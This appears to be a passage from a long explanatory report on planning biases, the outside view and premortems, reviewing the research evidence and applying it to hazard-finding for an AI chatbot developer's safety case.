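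Backward planners also expected more trouble from obstacles in Studies 1 and 2, although Study 2 asked only how hard it would be to stick to the plan. In Studies 3 and 4, where people planned real projects, the difference was not significant. Wiese and colleagues report an increase when they pool the four studies. But the effect sizes they list for Study 4 are almost identical to those for Study 1, apparently by mistake, so the pooled figures are unreliable.

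The researchers didn't count the obstacles that participants thought of, and people might rate interruptions as more likely without thinking of any new ones. They did count the steps in each plan, but backward planners listed significantly more only in Study 1, with an average of 12.9 compared with 11.8 and 11.4 in the other two groups.

Another, simpler possible explanation for the later predictions is that backward planners start by thinking about the deadline, which may pull their predictions toward it. Wiese and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the result, because participants wrote out a full plan before they predicted anything. If it explains most of the result, planning backward can produce a better date without revealing anything about what could go wrong.

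Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017) studied motivation and performance instead in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*. Their backward planners were more motivated, felt less pressed for time, expected more strongly to reach their goal and performed better. They could also think more clearly about the tasks, especially when the goal was complex. The research consisted of five studies with about 300 university students, according to KQED's *How Reverse Planning for Goals Can Help Students Succeed in School*. In one study, 44 students planned for an exam and all had to include the same 15 activities, so it could hardly show whether backward planning uncovers missing steps. The researchers write in Quartz's *The order in which you plan makes a difference* that students who planned backward for a final exam also scored higher on it.

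These results don't contradict those of Wiese and colleagues, because someone can expect to finish later and still be surer of finishing. But the explanations conflict. Wiese and colleagues think that reversing the order interrupts the smooth story of success and brings obstacles to mind. *Trying to Get Ahead?*, the Association for Psychological Science's summary of the 2017 research, instead suggests that starting from the goal means taking success for granted, while planning forward makes people think through what might stop them. Counting the obstacles people named would help settle which explanation is right.

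Both teams varied the direction of reasoning but kept success as the end point. Their experiments are therefore evidence about backcasting, but not about whether planners should imagine success or failure.

### The outside view

Kahneman and Tversky's remedy is for forecasters to set aside the details of the plan and ask how long similar projects took, an approach now usually called the outside view. Reference class forecasting is a formal version that starts from the recorded outcomes of a chosen group of past projects. Wiese and colleagues cite evidence that it has reduced delays and cost overruns in large construction projects.

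Kahneman and Tversky illustrated their correction procedure with a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, when books of that kind sell 4,000 on average. The publisher believes they could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling this proportion and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. The corrected forecast is therefore 0.6 of the way from the average to the publisher's estimate, or 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. Kahneman and Tversky offered the procedure as a suggestion and said that nobody had systematically tested it.

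A developer could correct a promised safeguard date in the same way. Suppose it releases the chatbot now and promises to have account screening running in 90 days. The numbers here are illustrative.

1. The developer chooses a reference class, ten earlier safeguards of roughly the same size.
2. It looks up how long they took. The average was 150 days, and two of them took more than 200.
3. The team gives its own estimate for the new safeguard, 90 days.
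4. The team judges that it could have said in advance which of two such projects would take longer 75% of the time. This gives 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5.
5. The corrected forecast is 150 + 0.5 × (90 − 150) = 120 days.

Even 120 days may be too soon. The formula moves an extreme guess toward the average, but it doesn't fully correct for a team that always guesses low. If the team had also estimated about 90 days for each of the ten earlier safeguards, its estimate of 90 days would be no reason to expect this project to go faster than those did. The best forecast would then be the average time they took, 150 days. Two of the ten took more than 200 days, so restricting access until the screening works would be safer than relying on any date.

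The outside view's main limit is that there may be few comparable cases. A developer may have built only three safeguards of this kind, all for much weaker models. Kahneman and Tversky suggest measuring overruns as percentages, so that quite different projects can be compared. The developer could then include filters, monitoring tools and perhaps other companies' projects. But Kahneman and Tversky also warn that sparse records are a poor guide to extreme outcomes, so even the two slow projects out of ten give only a rough idea of the risk of a long delay.

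Some forecasts have no useful reference class. Kahneman and Tversky's examples include the date by which someone will find an effective cure for leukaemia. There may also be no useful reference class for the missing method for telling attackers from biology students, and a developer that needs this method shouldn't predict in a safety case when it will be found.

Kahneman and Tversky claim only that looking at similar cases gives some protection against completely unrealistic forecasts. *Planning Fallacy*, a widely read forum post, goes too far when it recommends asking an experienced outsider how long similar projects have taken and accepting the answer, however long it sounds. In the computer tutorial study, the students said they usually finished such work about a day before the deadline. If they had predicted the same again, they would have been too pessimistic.

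### Safeguard dates and hazard lists

These researchers studied predictions much like the dates in a safety case, although most of their participants were students working alone. Dates set inside an AI company could well be even more optimistic. The British Psychological Society describes research from 2005 in which people made more optimistic time estimates after discussing a task as a group, partly because they focused on their own and their teammates' abilities. The researchers suggested combining individual forecasts instead. *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy* cites experimental evidence that paying people for accurate predictions reduces the bias, while paying them to finish quickly makes it worse. A developer racing to release a model is more like the people paid to finish quickly.

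Unlike these predictions, a list of hazards has no finishing date to compare with the real one, and a team can't correct it by moving it toward an average. The outside view also adds nothing to the list because, as Kahneman and Tversky say, people who use it do not try to work out how a plan might fail. The chatbot's developer could not have learned from a record of late safeguards that somebody might steal the model's weights.

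The students in the think-aloud study rarely mentioned problems, but they were asked when they would finish, so the study doesn't show that people who imagine success can't find hazards. The greater danger may be that a developer records a serious hazard without changing its estimate of the risk.

Delays can themselves be dangerous. Until account screening is running, the chatbot's deployment is safe only if the model lacks the dangerous ability. Using the earlier probabilities and ignoring theft, the chance that the deployment is unsafe is 0.5 during that time, compared with 0.14 once screening is running. If screening is ready after 150 days instead of 90, the chatbot spends 60 more days at the higher risk.

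## Running a premortem, and the evidence for it

Students who wrote worst-case stories about their own assignments thought of plenty of problems, then ignored them when they predicted a finishing date. A premortem instead uses this ability to produce a list of possible causes of failure, which can help a developer even if nobody's forecast changes.

Klein designed the premortem for teams whose members keep their doubts to themselves while they can still change the plan. McDermott, of the American research organisation MITRE, watched Klein demonstrate the problem at a class in 2022. Klein gave the audience time to read the agenda and asked for comments, but nobody spoke. When Klein then asked who had silently questioned the agenda, hands shot up. People had noticed several things that could have made the class harder to follow.

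### Klein's five steps

The premortem is a simple procedure that contractors who run sites for the US Department of Energy have used for years. Their association, the Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), added practical detail in a 2017 guide, *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification*.

1. The leader briefs the team on the plan. People need to know what was supposed to happen before they can explain why it didn't. EFCOG extends the briefing into the first period of operation, so that the team considers faults that would only show up in use while the designers can still fix them.
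2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Klein wants people who know the work and worry about it to feel safe speaking up, and once failure is a given, finding fault with the plan is no longer disloyal. EFCOG's facilitators describe a failure so bad that team members avoid each other's eyes in the street.
3. For a few minutes, everyone writes down reasons for the failure, alone. Klein particularly wants the ones people would normally leave out as impolitic. In one session an executive suggested that a billion-dollar environmental project had failed because interest faded when the chief executive retired. EFCOG bans talking at this stage, since the loudest people would otherwise set the direction and the rest would follow.
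4. Each person reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, and they keep going round until the group has recorded them all. Taking one at a time stops the first speaker from using up everybody else's list. Klein adds that people feel valued when they describe a weakness nobody else has mentioned.
5. The project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan. EFCOG has the whole team do this together and then gives each member, say, three sticky notes to put on the risks that worry them most. It also helps to take the list out again every three or four months, as a reminder of what to watch for.

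One of Klein's examples concerns software for planning military air campaigns. A team member who had sat silently through a long kickoff meeting said in the premortem that one of the algorithms wouldn't fit easily on some laptops used in the field, so users who needed quick answers would wait hours. The algorithm's developers then said they already had a much faster shortcut, which they had been reluctant to mention. Klein chose this example to illustrate the method, and nobody knows whether an ordinary review would have brought out the same facts later.

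### A premortem on the chatbot's safety case

An ordinary project can fail by being late, over budget or unpopular. A safety case fails in the way that matters most when the harm it ruled out occurs, so the leader should announce that harm, with a date. For the chatbot, the announcement might be:

"It is 1 December 2027, and the chatbot has been public for eleven months. Police have arrested a man with no laboratory training who made a biological weapon. His chat history shows that our model gave him far more help than any search engine offers, although we had argued in our safety case that this would not happen."

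The date makes the team think about the deployment after eleven months, when the developer has updated the model, some of the original staff have left and customers have built products that nobody planned for. The announcement uses the safety case's definitions of a novice and of serious help, so nobody can dismiss the disaster as outside the claim. The leader leaves out how the man got past the safeguards, because mentioning a stolen account, for example, would make many of the answers about stolen accounts.

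Here are four answers that people might write.

| Answer | Claim it puts in doubt | What the team can check |
|---|---|---|
| "He wrote in a language we had never tested the filter in." | The filter catches disguised requests | How the filter performs in every language the model handles well |
| "We updated the model in June and didn't repeat the proxy tasks." | The model lacks the ability | Whether anyone can release an update without new tests |
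| "Account screening flagged him in August, but the alert went to someone who had left." | Screening keeps attackers out | Who responds to a test alert |
| "Our safeguards weren't good enough." | All of them, and none in particular | Nothing |

The last answer would be true of any such disaster, so it only repeats the announcement. McDermott tells leaders to push people past answers such as "budget, time, or management". Here the leader could ask which safeguard failed and what it did. Somebody can check within a week whether the other three answers are likely and whether the developer has already dealt with them.

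EFCOG recommends inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project who is willing to question how things are done. For the chatbot, this could be a biologist or someone from customer support who knows what users type. EFCOG also advises holding the session early, when people can criticise the plan without seeming to criticise someone who has spent months on it. But the developer must also wait until the design is detailed enough for people to identify specific ways it could fail.

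### Where the 30% figure comes from

Klein's article cites only one piece of research, the 1989 work by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. They found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain rather than possible.

Certainty is easy to confuse with time perspective, but people can be unsure about past events, such as whether a parcel arrived yesterday, and sure about future ones, such as tomorrow's sunrise. Collins describes the result in *The premortem* as a comparison between a certain event and a possible one, and the gain seems to have come more from certainty than from looking back. If so, the leader of a premortem should above all avoid saying that the plan "may have failed", though the date is still useful for other reasons.

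Later accounts have made the finding stronger without any new experiment. Mitchell and colleagues counted reasons, and the Journal of Accountancy quotes them as writing that looking back from the future "might improve decision-making". Klein's 2007 article described the extra reasons as correctly identified, which turned a count into a measure of accuracy. Ten years later EFCOG, with Klein's article attached as its source, told nuclear contractors that the technique had increased the ability to identify risks by up to 30%.

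Mitchell and colleagues' count of reasons doesn't show whether a team would find more real hazards. Suppose a team lists ten reasons why the chatbot could fail, and four are real hazards. A 30% gain would give it thirteen reasons. If all three extra reasons are real hazards, the team has found seven, a 75% improvement. If none is, the team has still found four and has nine false leads to investigate instead of six.

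### Professional planners looking back on success

Rollier and Turner (1992), in *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, tested hindsight on people who planned for a living. The 64 participants averaged 20 years of business experience. About two-thirds were managers and professionals at a large information-processing company, and the rest were business school teachers who also consulted for it.

Each participant wrote plans for two small firms, a software maker and a disk-drive maker, after reading three one-page scenarios about each industry. For one firm, the scenarios described the future as still to come, and participants listed the strategies they would adopt. For the other, participants imagined that six years had passed and reconstructed the strategies that had led the firm to success. Nobody imagined a failure, so the experiment is evidence about hindsight, not premortems.

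Participants wrote an average of 15.0 planning statements when looking back and 13.5 when looking forward, a statistically significant gain of 11% but well short of 30%. Two retired planning executives rated all 128 plans on 18 questions and found no significant difference on any of them. When they scored each statement separately, the hindsight plans earned more points in total, but only because they contained more statements. The hindsight plans did not have a higher average score per statement or more statements specific enough to carry out.

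Rollier and Turner also asked participants to list conditions that the firm should monitor because they might call for a change of strategy. This list comes closest to a hazard list of anything they counted, and hindsight made no difference to its length. Participants listed 2.5 conditions when looking back and 2.6 when looking forward. Rollier and Turner suggest that the request stopped participants from looking back, because people can't monitor events that they are imagining as already over. A premortem avoids this by asking for the causes of trouble while people are still looking back.

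Some participants took to hindsight better than others, and one, a career forecaster, found looking back quite disagreeable. Half the participants wrote at least nine of their statements in the past tense, and this group's plans scored higher on several questions when they were looking back. Rollier and Turner think these people had stronger imaginations and had become absorbed in the exercise. But the same people also did better across the two sessions combined, so they may have been better planners or have tried harder.

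Rollier and Turner proposed that planners of large computer systems imagine that the finished system had failed. They expected this to help planners identify more possible causes of trouble, in more detail, but they had only tested imagining success.

### A flu plan and a torpedo

In *Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence*, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. The five conditions included a premortem, a list of pros and cons, and a list of cons alone. According to *The premortem*, the students' confidence fell about twice as far after a premortem as after either kind of list. The students then thought of solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group.

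Both the list of cons and the premortem made people think only about what was wrong with the plan. The extra drop in confidence after a premortem therefore can't be due to negative thinking alone, and Veinott and colleagues attribute it to both the certainty of the failure and the focus on reasons for it. But the result is only about confidence, and doesn't show whether the premortem group's lists were longer, more plausible, more novel or more complete, or whether the plan improved. The rebound in confidence is also a problem for a safety team, because people may feel reassured by a solution whether or not it works.

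Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) came much closer to measuring what a safety case needs. They recruited 101 experienced programme managers and engineers and randomly assigned them to teams of four to six, each trained in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team received the same plan, which was to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

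The faculty panel scored the risks and checked them against those missed in the real project, without knowing which method a team had used. It also scored each proposed change for creativity and usefulness. Observers at the sessions recorded how often people offered new risks, built on others' ideas, gave different perspectives or criticised an idea.

The premortem teams found significantly more risks that the panel rated as both creative and plausible. They also proposed better changes and were better at finding the risks that the real project had missed. *How to Catch a Black Swan* reports that the premortem outperformed brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests. The experiment therefore gives evidence about plausibility, novelty and coverage. It gives only partial evidence about whether the exercise changes the plan, because no one had to carry out the changes.

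This study is the best evidence that a premortem helps people find hazards, but it has limits. Its 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, so there were only about 17 to 25 teams, and because team members influence each other, the effective sample is smaller than 101. The coverage test used one project and counted only the risks that history had revealed, so a team would have got no credit in that test for naming a real danger that happened not to materialise.

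It is also hard to tell which part of the premortem produced its advantage. In Klein's version, people write alone before they talk, while brainstormers usually talk from the start. Keysor and colleagues cite a 1991 meta-analysis that found groups brainstorming together produce fewer unique ideas than people working individually. Some of the premortem's advantage could therefore come from silent writing, which a developer could add to any hazard review without imagining a disaster. Gallop and colleagues credit the premortem with making it easier for teams to raise things they would otherwise have chosen to ignore, and to share different perspectives.

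### Cadets on an obstacle course

*Premortem light* (2016) describes a shortened premortem that military cadets at Michigan Technological University used outdoors. Small teams attempted six unfamiliar field challenges, using the premortem for three and their usual way of checking a plan for the other three. With the premortem, they made significantly fewer errors and were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and the course took no longer overall. The first account covered 48 cadets and a fuller one covered 52, and the results followed the same pattern in both.

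This is evidence that a premortem can change what people do. But the cadets carried out their own plans within minutes and could see straight away whether the plans had worked. A developer may wait a year to learn whether its safeguards held, and may never hear about an attacker who got through. The results also don't show how many hazards the cadets identified, so they may have made fewer errors because they planned more carefully in general.

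The Michigan researchers then compared the premortem with a worst-case exercise, where people consider how badly a plan could go. Because both exercises focus on failure, this is a tougher test than comparing a premortem with a team's usual routine. Among 72 people assessing their group's plan for an engineering task, the two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions. Among 82 people assessing a complex and unfamiliar plan, the premortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, the two methods produced different kinds of reasons.

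A developer's plan is complex and partly unfamiliar even to the people who wrote it, so the second result may be more relevant. But the number of reasons is only the simplest of the five measures. The reasons also differed in kind, which suggests that a developer might learn something from asking both questions.

### Thirty-nine premortems at a nuclear site

Experiments with volunteers don't show whether premortems work on real projects. EFCOG examined 39 premortems from almost eight years of projects at the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex in South Carolina. The premortems produced 1,232 risks, with between 11 and 60 in each and an average of 32. A session took about three hours, including the discussion of remedies.

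Project teams later reviewed the work part by part, using guide lists, and added risks that the premortem had missed. Of 425 risks that reached the projects' official registers, 313 (74%) came from premortems and 112 from the later reviews. EFCOG concludes that the premortem finds risks far more efficiently than other techniques.

The figures don't establish this. The premortem always came first, so it got credit for every obvious risk and left the reviews with whatever remained. If the reviews had come first, they might have found most of the 425. The register figures also seem to come from the 19 projects that had got that far, which works out at about 16 premortem risks per project, compared with an average of 34 in the original sessions. Teams apparently merged or dropped about half of the risks people raised, so the number raised in a session is a poor measure of how many are worth keeping.

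EFCOG found that serious risks made up roughly the same share of the 112 later risks as of the risks from premortems. That share was 19% for the premortems, if "serious" means the top two categories, high risks and *force majeure* (events beyond anyone's control). The later reviews therefore probably found around 20 serious risks that experienced teams had missed in premortems. EFCOG suggests this happened because the teams knew more by then and the guide lists kept the reviews focused. This is an argument against relying on a premortem alone for a safety case. The premortems' 74% coverage is also an upper limit, since both methods may have missed some risks.

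Testimony from elsewhere is enthusiastic but even harder to interpret. Miller, who led an outside team that reviewed military concepts for the Pentagon from 2002 to 2007, reports that the team learned something new from every premortem in about two dozen reviews. Nobody ran the same reviews without a premortem, so it is unclear whether the team would have learned the same things anyway.

### Research since 2020

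More recent experiments with people have mostly studied confidence and teamwork. Keysor and colleagues compared 43 students, some of whom did a premortem alone and others in groups. They found no significant difference in how confident the students became or how well they felt they understood the plan, and took this as a sign that working in a group does no harm. With so few students, though, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. *Help! My team failed* examined how a premortem affects a group's perceptions and outcomes. Other recent experiments also had a group imagine success, so they belong with the direct comparisons.

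Language models make premortems quick and easy, since an AI agent can produce fifty reasons for a failure in less time than a human team needs to arrange a meeting. In June 2026, Product on Purpose, an online collection of thinking tools for AI agents, released a premortem that has the agent give every major cause an early warning sign, a remedy, an owner and a condition for abandoning the plan. Its documentation acknowledges that all the evidence for premortems comes from people in laboratories, workshops and teams, and warns against reading the 30% figure as "30% better decisions".

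Researchers have begun to test related ideas on AI models. *SIMMER* (2026) introduces a prompt called counterfactual foresight, which makes a model run structured checks for hidden or irreversible failures before it writes a plan. Across 100 tasks, plans that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote with this prompt had an average of 1.48 fewer failures. Of that reduction, 0.90 came from failures that appear immediately and 0.58 from ones that stay hidden at first. Irreversible failures fell by 0.18 from an average of 0.55 per plan, or about a third, but the 95% confidence interval for the reduction ran from 0.02 to 0.35, so the true benefit could be very small.

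The plans in this experiment improved, which matters more than longer lists. But the checks specified what the model should look for. A human premortem is meant to uncover causes that nobody had thought to put on a checklist, and the experiment doesn't show whether a model can do that.

Other work uses the premortem for different purposes. *InvThink* (2025) uses premortem reasoning to make language models safer. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tests a premortem prompt, among others, but the model has to produce a probability, so even a large improvement would be weak evidence of its ability to find hazards.

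*Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams* (2026) did count risks, though in software planning without a premortem. AI alone identified 4, a human team 11, and a team that worked with AI 13. The paper also gives capture rates of 36.4%, 78.6% and 86.7%, but these correspond to 4 out of 11, 11 out of 14 and 13 out of 15, so they can't be compared as shares of one common list. The most useful detail is that the mixed team had to review the AI's output and look explicitly for risks the AI had missed. In doing so, the team found a problem in the client's old website template that neither the AI alone nor the human team had noticed.

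A chatbot developer could do the same by having a model draft reasons for the imagined disaster and asking staff what the draft leaves out. It would be better for staff to write their own reasons before seeing the draft, for the same reason that Klein has people write before anyone speaks. If the safety case is about the same model that drafts the reasons, the developer is relying on it to disclose its own weaknesses.

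### How premortems go wrong

Some exercises called premortems don't ask the team to assume that the plan has failed. From the Green Notebook's *The Premortem Exercise* (2020), written for military leaders, opens by asking the team what worst things could happen, and the team answers by brainstorming aloud. The question may be a good one, but it treats failure as possible rather than certain. The experiments that support premortems provide little evidence for this version, because it omits both the assumption of failure and the silent writing.

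A premortem can also present the failure as certain but describe it too vaguely. "The chatbot turned out to be unsafe" invites general answers such as poor safeguards and commercial pressure. It is also a mistake to describe the disaster so fully that only one explanation fits. A developer can avoid both problems by specifying who was harmed and when, leaving out how it happened, and holding another session about a different disaster.

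People also tend to imagine the failures they already worry about. In *Cognitive Offloading in Agile Teams*, the human team concentrated on risks they remembered from recent projects and overlooked a change to outside software that later caused trouble. A safety team that has just dealt with a jailbreak, a prompt that tricks a model into ignoring its rules, will probably explain every imagined failure with another jailbreak. Asking each person in turn for a different reason helps a little, because the popular answer is soon used up, but it doesn't help if everyone came from the same project.

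A wish to avoid blame could also distort the list. Chatbot developers might write that the attacker was unusually skilled, or that a customer broke the terms of service. Both could be true, but developers can do more about a filter that a skilled attacker could beat than about the attacker's skill, so the leader should ask what in the company's own work allowed the outside cause to lead to harm.

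Even a good list is of little use if nobody acts on it. The game developers whom Roose and colleagues followed knew that their designs were too complex, but few scaled them back. Product on Purpose compares a premortem whose remedies nobody carries out to theatre, and warns against using one to justify a decision the company has already made. This is particularly tempting with a safety case, because a developer can hold a premortem the week before a release and cite it as proof of a thorough search. Klein has seen enough misuse of premortems in finance to write a paper about it with two former investors. The paper is titled *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid*, according to *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, a Capital Allocators podcast episode with all three.

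Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who ran premortems on national security plans, warn that results may leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for a strategy. They also warn that some participants may use the exercise to weaken or delay a plan in the hope of removing every risk. They therefore held their sessions quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record.

An AI company has similar reasons for secrecy, since a list of ways to get past its safeguards would be useful to attackers and embarrassing in court. But without a record, a regulator can't assess the company's search for hazards, and its own staff can't check next year whether anyone dealt with the alert that went to a departed colleague. A reasonable compromise is to record every cause and the company's response, leave out who suggested each one, and show the full list only to people who need it to assess the case.

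## Direct comparisons of imagined success and imagined failure

Only two groups of researchers appear to have directly compared a premortem, in which people imagine failure, with a preparade, in which they imagine success. Both groups measured confidence, but neither checked how many real hazards people found. Gallop's study of torpedo teams and Veinott's study of students working on a flu plan did not ask participants to imagine success.

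### A university's response to a security breach

Keysor and colleagues asked 53 students to imagine an email from their university's IT department. The email said there might have been a security breach the day before, and that anyone who didn't change their email password within five days would lose network access. The students rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were that this plan would succeed and how well they understood it. One group then imagined that the plan had failed completely and wrote down reasons. A second group did the same for complete success, and a third did an unrelated task. Everyone rated the plan again and then suggested improvements.

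The premortem group lost more confidence than the other two (F(2,51) = 4.02, p = .024). The reported effect size was large by the usual standards in psychology (d = .81). But each group had only about 18 students, so if the figure compares two groups, the true effect size could plausibly be anywhere between 0.1 and 1.5. Ratings of understanding followed a similar pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant (p = .077).

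Only the premortem group's confidence differed significantly from that of the students who did the unrelated task, so imagining success didn't make people noticeably more confident. Perhaps they already assumed the plan would work, much as Newby-Clark's students wrote "realistic" scenarios with almost no problems in them. With so few students, though, a modest rise would have been easy to miss.

The students' reasons and suggested improvements would tell us more about hazards than their ratings do, but Keysor and colleagues left both to later studies. The improvements would be easier to compare, because the success group's reasons would have to be reversed before they could be counted as hazards. For example, "everybody read the email" would have to become "nobody read the email". A password reset also has few ways to go wrong, so even a careful count might have shown little difference between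 the groups.

### Sports predictions, health goals and anagrams

The experiments in *Problems with Premortems* were much larger, with 2,345 participants in all, and concerned people's own predictions and goals. The researchers preregistered the first three, recording their plans before collecting data, and ran the fourth as a pilot.

| Study | Task | Paid for results? | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
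| 1 | Predicting the NBA basketball playoffs | Yes | 937 |
| 2 | Making fantasy football predictions | Yes | 708 |
| 3 | Achieving a health goal | No | 615 |
| 4 (pilot) | Solving anagrams | Yes | 85 |

Each study compared a premortem group, a preparade group and a third group. In some studies the third group did no exercise, and in others it thought about the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, which the researchers call a preflection. Participants made a prediction or set a goal, and those doing an exercise listed at least two reasons for the outcome. They could then try to improve their results, for example by doing research or changing their prediction. Participants reported their confidence after this step in the first three studies and before it in the pilot.

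The premortem lowered confidence, especially compared with the preparade, and also changed the causes people named. When people imagined failing, a larger share of the reasons they gave were outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and a smaller share involved their own skill or effort. Self-serving attribution is psychologists' term for the habit of taking credit for success and blaming circumstances for failure.

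The groups did not differ in what they did to improve their results. If they were about equal in size, the basketball study had roughly 310 people in each group, enough to detect quite a small difference. The preparade group gave more reasons within its control but didn't do more to improve, which counts against the idea that people who blame luck see no point in acting.

The researchers say the premortem makes a bias worse, but that may be unfair. Basketball results depend heavily on luck, so people who imagined failing may have described their chances accurately, while people who imagined succeeding gave themselves too much credit. Settling this would require knowing what actually causes good and bad predictions. The experiments do show that the imagined outcome affects which causes people think of, which matters to anyone listing causes.

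The work appeared in the Academy of Management's proceedings in 2022, but a full paper doesn't seem to have followed. Gandhi's curriculum vitae (2025) lists a writing prize for it and several talks on the subject, but no premortem paper among her publications, working papers or selected research in progress.

### Studies that came closer to counting hazards

As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have given one group a premortem and another a preparade, then checked which group found more of the real hazards. In *The premortem*, Collins calls the academic literature on premortems thin, and the newer work has not made this comparison. For example, the ten game teams that Roose and colleagues followed all imagined failure.

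The closest study about AI mixed imagined success with imagined failure. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people to describe the possible benefits and harms of a health tool. One group started straight away. Another group first read short AI-written stories in which such a tool helped or harmed someone. A third discussed stories of both kinds with simulated experts.

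In the group without stories, 79.1% of the harms fell into three categories: damage to health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and loss of privacy. The other groups spread their answers more widely over the 17 categories. Zhao and colleagues measured the spread with Shannon entropy, which is highest when answers fall evenly across all the categories. The scores were 2.329 without stories, 2.927 after reading and 3.701 after discussion. Raising 2 to the power of each score shows that the answers were as varied as if they had been spread evenly over about 5 categories without stories, 8 after reading and 13 after discussion.

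A wider range of harms is useful, but nobody checked whether the harms were realistic, and two coders agreed only moderately on how to classify them. Some participants may also have borrowed ideas from what they read. In the sample material Zhao and colleagues print, a stress monitor flags a patient for "possible emotional masking", and one participant named "masking of feelings" as a harm. Since everyone in the two story groups got both benefit and harm stories, the study can't show which kind helped. The range of benefits also widened, which suggests the stories made people think more broadly in general.

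In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) counted the risks named by 11 teams, made up of 40 young chatbot users from non-Western countries. Each team started from a list of AI risks and mapped their consequences. Some teams used a list from 45 AI practitioners. The others used a list from AI agents playing people with different interests in the system, such as designers, regulators and users. Teams with the agents' list named an average of 21.1 risks, compared with 15.6 for teams with the practitioners' list.

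Both lists consisted of risks, so the result does not compare imagined success with imagined failure. But the 35% difference came from changing what people read first, and it is larger than the 30% gain that prospective hindsight is known for. A team's starting material may therefore matter as much as the outcome it imagines, and a fair comparison of the two framings would have to use the same material for both.

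### What outward blame could do to a safety case

Nobody has studied self-serving attribution in an AI developer's premortem. The existing evidence comes from individuals judging their own predictions and goals, so applying it to developers is an inference. If developers behave the same way, they will mostly list attackers and bad luck as causes of failure, and include few causes involving the company's own tests, staffing and deadlines.

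The chatbot's developers might write that the attacker kept trying for months and never mention that managers had cut the red team's time from six weeks to two in order to meet the release date. An outside reviewer could think of a patient attacker without help, but only people inside the company know about the cut.

A list of this kind can look thorough but do little for the safety case. The chatbot's top claim is that no novice gets serious help, even one who tries hard, so an outward-looking answer such as "The attacker was persistent" casts no doubt on any sub-claim. An inward-looking answer such as "The red team had too little time to try persistent attacks" casts doubt on the sub-claim that the model lacks the dangerous ability, because the developer's evidence for it depends on the red team's work.

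The effect may be weaker in a company, because someone protecting their own reputation can blame another department. The filter's engineers may say that managers rushed them, and the managers may say that the filter was poor. Each cause is outside the speaker's control but within the company's. A session with several departments could produce many such causes, though one with only the filter's engineers probably wouldn't.

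A preparade could be distorted in the opposite direction. A team that takes credit for the imagined safe year may not think to list luck as a reason, such as no capable attacker having tried. If that kind of luck explains the safe year, the developer has learned little about whether its safeguards work.

Inviting outsiders helps only in part. They have no reason to protect the company, and Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, cite earlier work in which people overwhelmingly blamed the developers or users of algorithms for harm the algorithms caused. But people can blame a developer without knowing what it did wrong. In their own survey of 960 US adults, Li and colleagues found that people were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's output, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that came from earlier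 decisions about design and release, such as how developers collect and use data. An experienced auditor would know more than these members of the public, but would still have to be told about the release schedule.

### Asking separately for causes inside the company

The simplest remedy is to ask for the missing causes. Lenski, in *Future-proof an agreement with a premortem*, tells people to list every plausible reason why a decision failed and then ask which were within their control. This at least draws attention to the difference. But people can only sort the causes they have written down, so sorting won't reveal one that nobody mentioned, such as the red team's schedule.

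A safety team could instead start with a round about its own work. The leader might say:

"It is 1 December 2027, and a novice has made a weapon with our chatbot's help. Assume that he was no cleverer or luckier than we expected. Write down what we did, or failed to do, that let this happen. Include at least one cause related to our tests, one related to staffing and one related to a deadline. Describe the decision without saying who made it."

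In a second round, the leader asks for causes outside the company. The assumption about the attacker is meant to stop people from attributing the disaster to his skill or luck. Leaving out names makes it a little easier to criticise a decision when the person who made it is in the room.

Someone might answer that the team had tested the filter only on the previous version of the model, or that only one engineer could withdraw a bad update and she was on leave. The developer can check whether either is true, and might then repeat the tests before release or train another engineer to withdraw updates.

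Requiring a cause of each kind will produce some weak answers, because a team that had enough time will still have to say something about a deadline. The developer should treat these answers as leads to investigate. Nobody seems to have tested whether the prompt uncovers more real hazards. A team might still try it, because the extra round takes about ten minutes and has them consider causes that an ordinary premortem may miss.

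### Why explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely

Self-serving attribution affects which causes people name, but explaining an outcome also affects how likely they think it is. According to Hirt, people who imagine or explain how a hypothetical event could come about consistently rate it as more likely than people who don't. Tešić and Hahn likewise report that an explanation for an event increases people's confidence in it, and that people find simple explanations easier to believe.

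The usual account for this is that people have to assume temporarily that an outcome is true in order to explain it. While doing so, they look for facts that fit, read unclear evidence in its favour and spend less time on other possibilities. They don't fully undo these changes when they drop the assumption. Any task that makes people treat a possibility as true should therefore raise their confidence in it, even if they learn nothing new.

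The effect should make failure seem more likely after a premortem and success seem more likely after a preparade. It could explain much of the drop in confidence among Keysor's students, whether or not they had noticed anything wrong with the password plan.

A developer writing a safety case needs to distinguish a change in the team's mood from new information. Based on the earlier figures, the chatbot had a 0.14 chance of being unsafe, ignoring theft of the weights. If a premortem turns up nothing new, that estimate should not change, however worried the team feels.

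Now suppose that during the session somebody checks the alerts and finds they go to a colleague who has left. The team has good reason to raise the chance that screening fails, perhaps from 0.2 to 0.5. The chance of an unsafe deployment is then 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.275. The developer can say which fact changed the estimate and reverse most of the change by sending the alerts to someone else.

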